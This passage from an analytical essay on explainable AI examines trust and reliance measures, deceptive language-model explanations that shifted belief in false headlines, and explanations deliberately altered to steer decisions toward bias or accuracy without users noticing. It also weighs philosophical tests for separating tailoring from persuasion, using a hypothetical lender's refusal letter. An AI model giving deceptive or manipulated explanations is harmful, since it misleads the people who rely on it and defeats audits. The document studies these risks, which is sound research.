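Comparing a few hundred letters can show a regulator what a lender leaves out of them, but not whether they help readers judge the lender's decisions. To test that, researchers need to know when an AI system was right, and whether people accepted its output in those cases and rejected it when it was wrong. An explanation can convince people without helping them judge correctly, as shown by the drivers who switched to slower routes in Masters and colleagues' experiment.

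### Better measures than trust and satisfaction

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with its explanations. More trust is dangerous when the system is wrong, so a higher average trust rating isn't necessarily an improvement. Satisfaction ratings are no more reliable, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them.

A correctness rating may not show whether an explanation's advice would work. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) used language models to judge explanations of denied requests. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for having correct reasons. But when one explanation's advice would have got the request approved and another's would have failed, the ratings favored the first only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers asked one judge directly whether the advice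 would work, the figure rose to about 97%.

The judges weren't people, but a loan applicant could easily make the same mistake. An applicant might score −6 under the hypothetical lender's formula, partly because of a missed payment. The missed payment is a correct reason for the refusal, but without it the score would still be −2.

A better measure is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can fail by accepting wrong outputs (overreliance) or rejecting right ones (underreliance). Suppose three loan officers review the same 100 AI recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong.

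| Officer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Selective | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 84 | 10% |
| Suspicious | 40 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 55 | 11% |

The last column uses a measure from Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*:

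false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The suspicious officer accepts the fewest wrong recommendations but makes by far the most bad decisions, and has nearly the same false trust as the selective officer. No single column is therefore enough to compare the officers. False trust also depends on how often the system errs. If only 5 of the 100 recommendations were wrong, the officer who accepts everything would have a false trust of 5% without being any more careful.

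All these measures require knowing the right answer. Lenders often don't know it, since an applicant they refuse never gets the chance to repay. This is one reason experiments in this area tend to use exam questions, news headlines and old records with known outcomes.

### Comparing expectation with experience

Recommender systems allow another kind of test, because people can try what the system recommends. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney of UT Austin used it in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), which contrasts satisfying users with promoting items to them. A person rates an item after reading the explanation, then rates it again after trying it. The error is

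d = rating after the explanation − rating after trying the item

The difference d is the rating a person expects to give an item, based on its explanation, minus the rating they give after trying it. The explanation oversold the item if d is positive and undersold it if d is negative. An average d near zero doesn't show that the explanations were accurate, because errors can cancel out. If two people expect to rate a book 5 and 1, and both give it 3 after reading it, each was wrong by two points but the average d is zero. Researchers therefore also check whether expected and actual ratings are correlated.

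In *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), a study of music recommendations, explanations hardly helped people judge whether they would like an artist. Participants saw an explanation based on popularity or friends' tastes, rated how likely they were to listen to the artist, and later rated the music itself. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.17. The explanation that made people most eager to listen was not the one whose artists they liked best afterward, although the ratings after listening were close for all but one of the explanations. Some of the mismatch may come from the questions, since wanting to hear an artist isn't quite the same as expecting to like them.

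Studies that skip the second rating can't detect overselling. In *From latent factors to language* (2025), explanations didn't change how people rated a recommended film, but people who read them were generally inclined to follow the recommendation. The study can't show whether that inclination served them well. *Tell Me the Good Stuff* (2025) compared explanations that gave only a film's good points with ones that also gave its bad points. It measured effectiveness by asking people whether they had enough information to assess the film, but someone could sincerely say yes and still hate the film after watching it.

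### One side of the argument, or both

Palod and colleagues tested whether explanations help people who can't check an answer themselves. They recruited high school graduates and showed each of them eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

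The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another also saw a one-sided explanation, which was a second model's argument that the answer was correct. A third saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the answering model produced before its answer, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace. The last group saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be correct and why it might not.

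| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | False trust | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 47.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 66.0% | 43.9% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

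The last column is calculated from the first two. For example, people who saw no explanation accepted 57.3% of the answers, and 47.3% of those were wrong, so they accepted wrong answers in 27.1% of all cases. Since half of all the answers were wrong, they accepted 54.2% of the wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are persuasive but not informative, because they make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The table doesn't support this for traces. People who saw traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers than people who saw no trace or explanation, and almost the same share of the wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw two-sided explanations, compared with 53.8% for the group who saw neither. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better, since they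 raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 4 points, but they also raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 14.

The group without explanations also had the highest false trust. Palod and colleagues suggest that these participants didn't know enough to tell whether an answer was right when they saw only the answer. That is probably correct, but it implies that every kind of explanation gave people some useful information.

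The case for two-sided explanations is stronger. People who saw them had the lowest false trust and accepted wrong answers least often, but still accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation. The paper says only two-sided explanations had this combination of effects, although summaries had the same effects to a smaller degree.

The evidence is still thin. The paper calls some differences significant but gives no p-values or confidence intervals for them. The percentages suggest that people accepted about 45 of 96 wrong answers with two-sided explanations and 52 of 96 with no explanation. If the judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 31% of the time. But each person made several judgments, so they weren't independent, and the true uncertainty is probably greater.

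Two-sided explanations argue against right answers as well as wrong ones, so people accepted fewer right answers with them than with traces (67.7% versus 75.0%). If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would judge about 66% of its answers correctly with two-sided explanations and 72% with traces. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time. This isn't a forecast, because people would presumably trust a system more if they knew it was that accurate, but it suggests that two-sided explanations are most useful where errors are common or serious.

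Two-sided explanations may also suit some recipients better than others. Among people who thought they might be able to solve a problem with more time, 64% of judgments were correct with two-sided explanations and 47% with none. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, 62% were correct with two-sided explanations and 80% with none. Few people chosen for this study would have known the answers, so the second comparison could easily be due to chance. If it held up, it would be a reason to show the arguments against an answer mainly to people who can't check the answer themselves.

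### The explanations people called helpful

The same experiment shows why satisfaction is a poor guide. After each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants called the one-sided explanations helpful in 83% of responses, the highest rate, even though a different model had written them afterward. The traces came from the model that gave the answer, but participants called them helpful in only 56.5% of responses. Their length may be part of the reason. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who had to find errors in such traces complained that they were long, repetitive and hard to follow.

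People accepted 86.7% of the answers when they called the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they called it helpful (55.8%) than when they didn't (66.7%). With two-sided explanations, people judged more answers correctly when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they didn't (50.9%).

Disliking a trace is not a reliable way to spot a wrong answer, though. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained language models on grade-school mathematics and checked their reasoning automatically. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. A reader who found the mistake in such a trace might reject a correct answer. These models were trained for the experiment, so the figure may not apply to commercial ones.

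### Good arguments for false verdicts

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested explanations that argued for something false. Each of the 589 participants rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI system's verdict and could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it, written by the early language model GPT-3. Everyone got a mixture of honest feedback and deceptive feedback, which called true headlines false or false headlines true.

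A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. All four effects were statistically significant. The verdicts were equally wrong with and without explanations, so the additional effect is good evidence that the explanations themselves misled people.

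Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional. A simpler reason is that honest explanations often agree with what people already think. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it doesn't show that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones when ratings have equal room to move in either direction.

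When people read deceptive explanations of false headlines, those who thought they knew more about the topic believed the headlines slightly more than others did. People who did well on a test of resisting quick, intuitive answers were no less affected by these explanations. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a deceptive verdict, but adding an explanation didn't widen the gap between them and people who trusted it less.

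Explanations were 0.35 points less effective at making people believe false headlines when they were logically invalid, meaning that the explanation could be true without the verdict being true. The researchers found no such difference for true headlines. Teaching people to look for gaps in an argument might therefore help, but not when a valid argument starts from a false premise.

The explanations in this study were arguments about the news and didn't describe how the AI reached its verdict. They are still relevant to XAI because users may mistake a claim about the world for a description of the model.

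### Who trusted wrong answers

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked which readers are most likely to keep trusting an AI when it is wrong. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, along with a language model's answer to each question and its explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and reported what they had based the rating on. They said they had relied mainly on the explanation in about 65% of cases, whether the answer was right or wrong.

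The paper's main result is that trust was nearly the same for wrong answers (4.53) and right ones (4.59) when people said they had relied on the explanation. When they said they had relied on their own knowledge, trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Someone who recognized an error would naturally credit their own knowledge, so the main result leaves out many of the errors that people caught. Across all cases, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers, a small but statistically significant difference.

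Whether people trusted right answers more than wrong ones depended heavily on the subject. In mathematics and logic, they trusted right answers about one point more, and the gap was similar in law and in history. They trusted wrong answers more in medicine and biology (5.10 against 4.76), and also in business. People trusted wrong answers much less than right ones on easy questions, but slightly more on hard ones. Wrong answers also kept people's trust better when the explanation sounded like a sober expert than when it flattered the reader. Similarly, doctors in Han and colleagues' experiment trusted classifiers more when an explanation matched their medical knowledge, even if it was unfaithful.

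The table shows how much less each group trusted wrong answers than right ones. A small difference means the group trusted both almost equally.

| Group | Drop in trust when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|
| No degree | 0.19 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.56 |
| Master's degree | 0.59 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 0.51 |
| Aged 18–24 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Aged 45–54 | 0.60 |
| Aged 55–64 | 0.57 |
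| Aged 65 and over | 1.07 |
| High trust in AI before the study | 1.17 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that the most susceptible people are the young, the less educated and those who already trust AI. The age and education results may partly reflect the same people, because the researchers recruited some participants at a university, where many of the youngest would not yet have a degree. The oldest group was also small. In these comparisons, the researchers treated every answer as an independent observation, which makes group differences look more certain than they are.

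People with high initial trust rated wrong answers relatively highly (4.61), but they rated right answers higher still (5.78). They distinguished between the two better than any other group in the table, so by that measure they weren't especially gullible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites stronger evidence for concern, from research in which people with more favorable attitudes to AI overrelied on it more, and attitudes predicted error detection better than demographics did.

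The study by Fan and colleagues measured reported trust rather than reliance, because participants never had to accept or reject an answer. Someone who rates their trust in a wrong answer at 4.5 out of 7 might still check it before acting. The researchers propose marking each citation and figure in an explanation as verified or unverifiable. They haven't tested this, but it would give readers something besides tone to judge the explanation by.

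### When readers can check the answer

Some experiments have found that explanations help people reject wrong answers. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI help. Those who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, while those who also saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5%. Accuracy was 55.5% with explanations by human experts and 47.0% with the AI's probabilities.

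The language model's explanations helped people both agree with right predictions and recover from wrong ones. People who saw only the prediction agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. Together with their overall score, these figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw the language model's explanations scored 72.5% overall but recovered from fewer than half of the wrong predictions, so they must have agreed with more than 87.5% of the right ones. In this study, people also gave their highest ratings to the explanations that helped them.

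Differences between the questions probably explain much of the contrast with the engineering exam. An LSAT question usually contains the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone who has forgotten their calculus can't check an explanation of a physics problem this way.

Outside evidence can also help people judge correctly. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, reported in Sun's thesis, explanations didn't increase overreliance compared with showing none, and participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence provided to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Participants who said they relied more on the AI used the explanations more, while those who relied on it less used the evidence more. Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased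 reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

An applicant who is refused a loan can confirm that they missed a payment, but not how much it counted. A loan officer who can change the inputs and see the new score can check both.

### Altered explanations that improved decisions

The misleading explanations discussed so far supported wrong answers, but *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) found that false explanations can also lead people to right ones. Participants decided whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, or whether it was toxic. They saw an AI recommendation with a feature attribution for the inputs or, in the text tasks, for the words.

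The researchers recorded how 272 people responded to different explanations, then trained a small model to predict people's decisions from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the task. They then used the model to produce attributions meant to steer people toward a chosen decision. These attributions still favored the AI's recommendation overall, but otherwise did not reflect how the AI worked. Nearly 1,200 other people then made decisions with either these attributions or ordinary ones from LIME or SHAP.

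In one version, Li and Yin tried to make people's decisions less fair. In the reoffending task, for example, they steered people toward predicting that Black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. They measured fairness by comparing how often people made each kind of mistake about the two groups, such as predicting that a defendant would reoffend when they didn't. A difference near zero means the decisions were fair by this measure.

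| Task | Effect of explanations altered to cause bias | Effect of explanations altered to help |
|---|---|---|
| Income | less fair on false positives | more accurate |
| Reoffending | less fair on false positives | more accurate |
| Political bias in text | less fair on false negatives | more accurate |
| Toxic text | possibly less fair on false positives (p < 0.1) | no significant difference |

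The harmful explanations therefore worked in three of the four tasks, though on only one of the two measures of fairness in each. This is still worrying because the AI's recommendations were the same whichever explanation people saw, so an auditor who examined only the recommendations would find nothing wrong.

In the other version, the researchers tried to make people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. They estimated the best decision for each case by combining the AI's recommendation with judgments people had made without AI, then altered the explanations to steer participants toward that decision. Accuracy improved in the same three tasks. In the toxicity task, people with ordinary explanations were already right more than 80% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

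Participants rated both kinds of altered explanation about as transparent, useful and understandable as the ordinary ones, and trusted the AI about as much. Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to detect anything abnormal. The evidence is indirect, because each person saw only one kind of explanation and the researchers compared ratings rather than asking whether anything looked wrong. But if altered explanations get about the same ratings as ordinary ones, a company can't use those ratings to show that its explanations are honest.

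An unfaithful explanation may lead to a better decision than a faithful one. Suppose the invented lender knows from past cases that people like the refused applicant usually repay, so the refusal is probably a mistake. The true contributions, measured from zero, are +6 for income, −6 for debt, −4 for the missed payment and +1 for the address. An officer who sees them may find the refusal reasonable and confirm it. Now suppose the software shows +6, −1, −1 and −7 instead. These figures also add up to −3, but they make the address look like the main reason for the refusal. The officer thinks this is a poor reason and approves the loan.

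The decision has improved, but the officer now has a false idea of the formula. They may tell the next applicant that debt hardly matters, or override a sound refusal because they think it was based on an address. Li and Yin measured accuracy while people were seeing the altered explanations, so their experiment can't show whether people would later make such errors. The false figures would look better than the true ones in a study that counted only correct decisions, even though they would fail any test of faithfulness.

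Such a manipulation may be unnecessary, whether or not it could ever be permissible. The software already needs an estimate of the right decision to choose which way to steer people. It could show the officer that estimate, or warn that the recommendation is probably wrong, without altering the true contributions. Li and Yin didn't compare their altered explanations with a plain warning, so it is unclear whether the false figures achieved anything that an honest message couldn't.

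## Tests for telling tailoring from persuasion

Li and Yin's false attributions led people to better decisions, so good decisions can't be the only sign of an honest explanation. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed other ways to tell an explanation that suits its recipient from one that merely wins the recipient over. Their tests disagree about a letter like this one from the hypothetical lender:

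"We refused your loan because of your debts and a payment you missed in the past year. Without the missed payment, we would have approved it."

Both sentences are true of the formula, s = 2I − 3D − 4M + Y. The applicant scored −3 (I = 3, D = 2, M = 1, Y = 1), and approval requires at least 0. But three more years at the same address would also have brought approval, and the letter doesn't mention the address.

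### Giving up faithfulness

Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive from persuasive explanations by their faithfulness. A descriptive explanation is the most faithful one possible in a given form, such as a decision tree (a branching series of questions). A persuasive explanation is less faithful than that, often because it accommodates the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts trust and understanding as persuasive goals because both depend on how people think, so the term "persuasive" is not a criticism in itself. Herman leaves open when it becomes unethical to adjust an explanation in order to persuade.

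Herman worries mainly about how researchers choose explanation methods. People tend to trust and understand models that match their expectations, so if researchers keep the methods that users rate highly and build new ones on them, the methods may drift toward what users already believe, including their mistakes. Herman offers no experiment, but doctors in Han and colleagues' study trusted unfaithful explanations that matched their medical knowledge. Choosing methods by those doctors' trust would have encouraged this drift.

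As a test, Herman's distinction between descriptive and persuasive explanations classes too many as persuasive. Herman describes simplification as one of the most common persuasive treatments, so a short summary of a huge model would count as persuasive even if nobody meant to persuade anyone. The label also depends on how the explanation's form is described. Herman lets a form include a size limit, such as trees less than ten levels deep, and the most faithful tree within that limit would then be descriptive. But elsewhere Herman grows a tree 40 levels deep, removes everything below level 10 and calls the result more persuasive. The standard algorithm in that example picks each question without looking ahead, so stopping at a given level produces the same tree as growing a deeper one and cutting it back to that level.

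The lender's letter has the same problem. Suppose the form is a sentence naming the two inputs that took away the most points. If points are measured from an applicant with zero for everything, those inputs are debt (−6) and the missed payment (−4), so the letter is descriptive. If points are measured from the lender's average applicant, the two inputs are the missed payment and the address, at −4 each, and debt comes third at −1.5. A sentence naming the missed payment and the address would then be more faithful than the letter at the same length. A lender that may choose both the form and the reference case can therefore pass Herman's test without mentioning the address.

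### Distorting only what made no difference

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, starts with the ideal gas law to show when a falsehood can be useful. The law treats gas particles as if they didn't affect one another. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions hardly change how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so the false assumption shows which factors matter. At high pressure the interactions do matter, and physicists need a different law.

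Sullivan contrasts this with a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modelers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put too much of the blame on farms, and the modelers later dropped the assumption. The lender's letter has a similar effect, since it attributes the refusal entirely to the applicant's finances and omits a rule that works against people who have recently moved.

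Sullivan borrows a standard from the philosophy of science called minimalist idealization, which allows a model to omit or distort only what makes no difference to the result. The philosopher Will Fleisher had argued that feature attributions are idealizations of this kind because, as Sullivan describes his argument, they simplify the model, mark what made a difference and focus on a particular causal pattern. Sullivan objects that Fleisher shows only that the methods are meant to do this, not that they succeed. Focusing on one pattern can also leave out real causes, as the lender has done.

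To check for success, Sullivan examines five features of an idealization and whether they fit together. The table applies them to the letter.

| Feature | What it covers | The lender's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | what the explanation is for | understanding the refusal, or getting a loan next time |
| Practice | how the explainer simplifies, and what justifies it | naming only the inputs that mattered |
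| Ideals | the values behind the practice | simplicity, and leaving out only what made no difference |
| Rules | tests of whether the explanation meets those ideals | the refusal must stand without the omitted inputs |
| User-facing explanation | what the recipient sees, and whether its limits are clear | nothing indicates that the letter omits anything |

Sullivan considers three possible rules. Write b for the original model and e for the simpler model behind the explanation. The *map* rule requires the two to agree on every case:

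b(x) = e(x) for all x

The *elimination* rule looks at one decision. If N is the set of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant, removing any of them, alone or together, must leave the decision unchanged:

b(X − R) = b(X) for every R within N

The *prob* rule relaxes either of these by requiring only that it hold with a probability above some threshold t.

Suppose the lender describes its formula to applicants without the address, as 2I − 3D − 4M ≥ 0, and this version gives the right decision for 90% of them. It fails *map* but passes *prob* with a threshold of 85%. The other 10% all got a loan only because of their time at an address, so a simplification can pass *prob* while being wrong in every case the address decided.

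*Elimination* seems stricter, but its result depends on what "removing" an input means. The letter treats income and the address as irrelevant. If removing an input means setting it to zero, the score is −4 without the address, −9 without income and −10 without either. The lender refuses each time, so the letter passes. If removing the address means replacing it with a typical four years, the score is 6 − 6 − 4 + 4 = 0, the lender approves, and the letter fails. The test therefore still requires choosing a reference case. Sullivan's framework at least offers a way to choose one, based on the explanation's purpose. Four years is the right comparison for someone who wonders whether the lender treats newcomers fairly.

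Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP often fail as minimalist idealizations. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best explanation method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Other researchers hid the most important input from both LIME and SHAP. The conclusion is provisional because Sullivan knows of no experiment that tests *elimination* directly.

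Counterfactual explanations fail for a different reason. They are true of the model, but researchers use them both to explain a decision and to advise people what to do next, and these purposes need different idealizations. An explanation of the model can ignore how the inputs affect one another in the world if the model ignores it too. Advice has to take these effects into account, because someone who takes a better-paid job may have to move house, which reduces their years at their current address. Sullivan finds that most methods for generating advice don't try to represent such causal links, and that researchers often test whether people understand the model rather than whether they could follow the advice.

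Sullivan allows advice to leave out even the main reason for a decision, as long as the recipient can tell that the advice isn't an explanation. The lender claims to give reasons in the first sentence of its letter, so the letter fails. If the lender replaced both sentences with "To qualify next time, wait until the missed payment is more than a year old," the letter would pass. This rule is sensible for someone who only wants a loan, but it is weak protection for someone who might want to object, because they can know that a letter isn't a full explanation without knowing what is missing.

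### Actual reasons and good reasons

Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, separate explanations, which give the actual reasons for a decision, from justifications, which give good reasons for it. The two are the same when the actual reasons are ethically sound. In XAI they often differ, for instance when a program "explains" a prediction with access only to that prediction, or when researchers pick the explanations that people like best. Freiesleben and König admit that people also often justify their actions without giving, or even knowing, their actual reasons, but they want XAI to meet a higher standard. They think explanations should help people decide whether to trust a model, and that designers shouldn't use them to persuade people to trust it.

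"The formula takes away four points for a missed payment" is an explanation in this sense, while "People who miss payments often have trouble repaying" is a justification, possibly a good one. A letter that attributes a refusal to unstable employment clearly does not explain the decision, because the formula ignores employment stability, even though many lenders would consider unstable employment a good reason to refuse a loan.

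The test doesn't catch the letter that leaves out the address, because the debt and the missed payment are actual reasons. They are also the reasons the lender could most easily defend. By naming only reasons like these, a lender can write a justification that contains nothing false. To catch this, the test would have to require every important actual reason, and someone would have to decide which reasons are important.

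Freiesleben and König are less troubled than Sullivan by unfaithful explanations. They argue that a simple explanation can't match every aspect of a complex model, and that explanation methods accurately describe the aspects they do cover. For them, the danger is that people read too much into the explanations. They and Sullivan all see value in using several methods together. Sullivan notes that an attack designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, although attacks on SHAP also affected LIME. There is no settled rule for combining explanations that conflict, and several at once can confuse people, so Sullivan thinks this approach may suit only engineers auditing a model.

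### What the recipient can do with the truth

A half-truth often stops persuading people once they learn what it left out. Monotonic explanations in AI planning rely on a similar idea, since the plan must still look best after any further correction to the recipient's beliefs. Masters and colleagues' contrastive agent would fail this test as soon as drivers considered a faster route.

Masters and colleagues match their agents to an existing ranking of dishonesty, which runs from half-truths, the mildest kind, through withholding information and bullshit to outright lies. They class the contrastive agent's comparisons as half-truths and the flattering agent's praise as bullshit. The half-truths changed people's routes more than twice as often as the flattery did, so how blameworthy a deception is may be a poor guide to how well it works.

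With the lender's letter, it is hard to decide which of the applicant's conclusions must survive once the omitted facts are known. The applicant may conclude from the letter that the formula led to a refusal and that the address had nothing to do with it. Learning how the address counted would overturn only the second conclusion, and the lender could protest that the letter was never meant to support it. A fair test would be to ask readers what they concluded, add the omitted facts one at a time, and see which conclusions they give up.

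The test should be limited to facts about the model, because almost any explanation would fail if it counted every fact that could show a conclusion no longer holds. For example, an applicant who gets the full breakdown may decide that the refusal was deserved, then discover that the bank's own system was down when the payment was due. The outage affects whether the refusal was fair, but the breakdown still described the formula accurately.

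An explanation passes a test of results if the recipient makes better judgments afterward. If researchers look only at the recipient's current decision, beneficial manipulation also passes. For example, the false contributions that led the hypothetical loan officer to approve a sound loan would pass.

The false figures mislead the officer if someone asks what would have happened without the missed payment. They attribute only one lost point to that payment, so they suggest a score of −3 + 1 = −2, still a refusal. The true score would have been −3 + 4 = 1. Testing people on such follow-up questions, as well as on the original decision, would distinguish a useful explanation from a useful falsehood.

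Even so, results measure how much an explanation helps, not how honest it is. An accurate explanation that nobody understood would score badly, and one that helped with one task might hinder another. The lender's letter helps the applicant judge when to apply again but makes them less likely to realize they have grounds to complain.

### Intent and interest

Ordinary ideas of deception also involve motive. Tekkesinoglu separates unintentional deception, which arises from the limits of a method or from human factors such as cognitive biases, from intentional deception, which can be fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Blaming unstable employment would be fabrication if the lender knew this was false. Leaving out the address to avoid a complaint would be concealment. A lender that chose a reference case because it reduced the address's contribution to zero might be manipulating the explanation.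 If the lender used the same reference case because it came with the software, it would be in the gray area that Tekkesinoglu describes, especially if it knew the effect and did nothing.

Motive matters for blame and punishment, but it is a poor guide to whether an explanation does harm. Ehsan and Riedl (2021) point out in *Explainability pitfalls* that explanations can do harm even when nobody intends to manipulate anyone. The applicant is equally misinformed whether the lender left out the address for brevity or to hide it.

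It is easier to observe whether an explainer benefits from an explanation than whether it intends to mislead. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) starts from the economic incentives to build dishonest AI. It reports an experiment in which altered versions of the explanations that a well-known method produced for a text classifier could fool the 200 participants. A regulator could ask whether a lender gains from what its letters leave out, and whether the letters consistently favor the lender. It would look suspicious, for example, if letters to settled residents mentioned that their address counted in their favor, while letters to newcomers never mentioned the address.

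But an innocent rule could produce the same pattern. If the lender's software lists the three largest contributions measured from zero, the explanation will mention time at an address to someone who has lived there ten years and gets +10 for it, but not to a newcomer, who gets at most +1. The pattern is a good reason to investigate and to change the rule, but it doesn't prove that the lender meant to deceive.

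Conversational systems make both intent and harm harder to assess. Alpsancar and Klenk (2026), in *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, a chapter of *Social explainable AI*, argue that skillful users with a "healthy distrust" can steer an adaptive system toward an explanation that is relevant and adequate for them. They add that this takes a lot of skill, which is in tension with the promise that AI saves effort. Interaction and a human-like manner can also make a system seem trustworthy regardless of the quality of its explanations. Such a system might help an applicant who knew to ask about the address more than a letter would, but it might only leave other applicants more satisfied.

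### Where the tests disagree

The table compares the lender's letter with a false letter about unstable employment and with the altered figures that led the officer to a good decision.

| Test | Letter that hides the address | Letter blaming unstable employment | Altered figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most faithful in its form | depends on the form and reference case | fails | fails |
| Distorts only what made no difference | passes measured from zero, fails against a typical stay | fails | fails |
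| Gives actual reasons | passes | fails | fails, since it misstates how much each reason counted |
| Survives further facts about the model | the refusal does; the belief that the address was irrelevant doesn't | fails | fails |
| Improves judgment | helps with reapplying, hinders objecting | fails | passes for this decision, fails on follow-up questions |
| Honest motive | depends on why the lender wrote it | fails if the lender knew | passes |

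The tests give mostly the same result for the employment letter. They give different results for the altered figures because some test for truth and others for benefit or motive. The tests of truth should take priority for anyone who needs to rely on explanations in later cases, since the officer will use the false figures in the next decision.

The letter that hides the address is harder to judge because most of the verdicts depend on a further choice, usually about what the applicant wanted to know. The letter is a good answer if the applicant asked only how to qualify next time, but it is misleading if they asked why the lender refused, because it gives no hint that the address could have changed the decision. Of the tests in the table, adding the missing facts and seeing which beliefs change comes closest to detecting this omission, and it doesn't require establishing the lender's motive.

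An applicant can't run any of these tests alone, because they require the formula, other people's letters or knowledge of the lender's intent. Several designs are meant to let someone else do the checking, or to remove the opportunity to persuade.

### Keeping a record of what changed

Herman proposes splitting the work into two steps. Designers first produce the most faithful explanation they can in an understandable form, without trying to make it short, and test it against the model. They adapt it to its users only after that. The first step would produce the 40-level tree, and the second would cut it to ten levels. Anyone with access to both versions can see what the adaptation removed.

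Herman also considers building the user's expectations directly into the calculation. The idea is to add a penalty for disagreeing with what the user expects:

C × Σ (user's expectation − explanation's prediction)²

C runs from 0 to 1 and represents how strongly users trust their own judgment over the explanation. Suppose the lender adds this to an ordinary squared-error measure of faithfulness. The formula gives the applicant −3, but the applicant, who thinks only income and debt count, expects 0. The explanation's best compromise e then minimizes (−3 − e)² + C(0 − e)², which gives

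e = −3 / (1 + C)

The explanation predicts a score of −3, the true score, when C = 0, −2 when C = 0.5, and −1.5 when C = 1. The size of the concession is at least explicit. Herman acknowledges that people's knowledge takes substantial resources to record and that any trait left out of the calculation could still bias the explanation. The two-step approach seems more practical, though Herman tested neither approach.

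For the lender, the first step would produce all four contributions, the cutoff and the reference case, and the second would produce the letter. A regulator could compare the two and see that the address was missing from the letter. But the procedure wouldn't stop the lender from removing it, and a measure of lost faithfulness wouldn't show whether the applicant needed the missing part.

Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, extend the idea to many audiences. They propose a single versioned record of claims, evidence, assumptions and disagreements, from which designers prepare a separate view for each audience. Each view must mark its simplifications and point to the supporting material or to someone with the relevant expertise. A change in the record triggers a review of every view that depends on it. If the lender halved the weight on the address, for instance,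 it would have to check the officer's screen, the applicant's letter and the regulator's file together.

The requirement to identify simplifications is the most useful part for the applicant. A letter based on such a record would have to add something like "We also considered how long you have lived at your address, which this letter does not explain." This sentence doesn't give the direction or size of the effect, but it gives the applicant something to ask about.

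In a related proposal, Zhu and colleagues ask developers who substitute a simpler model for a complex one to state how much disagreement between the two is acceptable, including for relevant groups and borderline cases. The lender's formula without the address is right about everyone who has just moved in, because Y = 0 adds nothing, so all its errors concern people who have stayed longer. Reporting the 90% match by length of stay would expose this weakness.

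Zhu and colleagues also warn that keeping the views up to date costs money and that privacy rules may stop recipients from seeing the evidence. A shared record can also become the authorized interpretation, so they recommend independent accounts where people need to challenge the official one. This concern applies to the lender, which would write the record itself. If the record measured everything from zero, every view would too.

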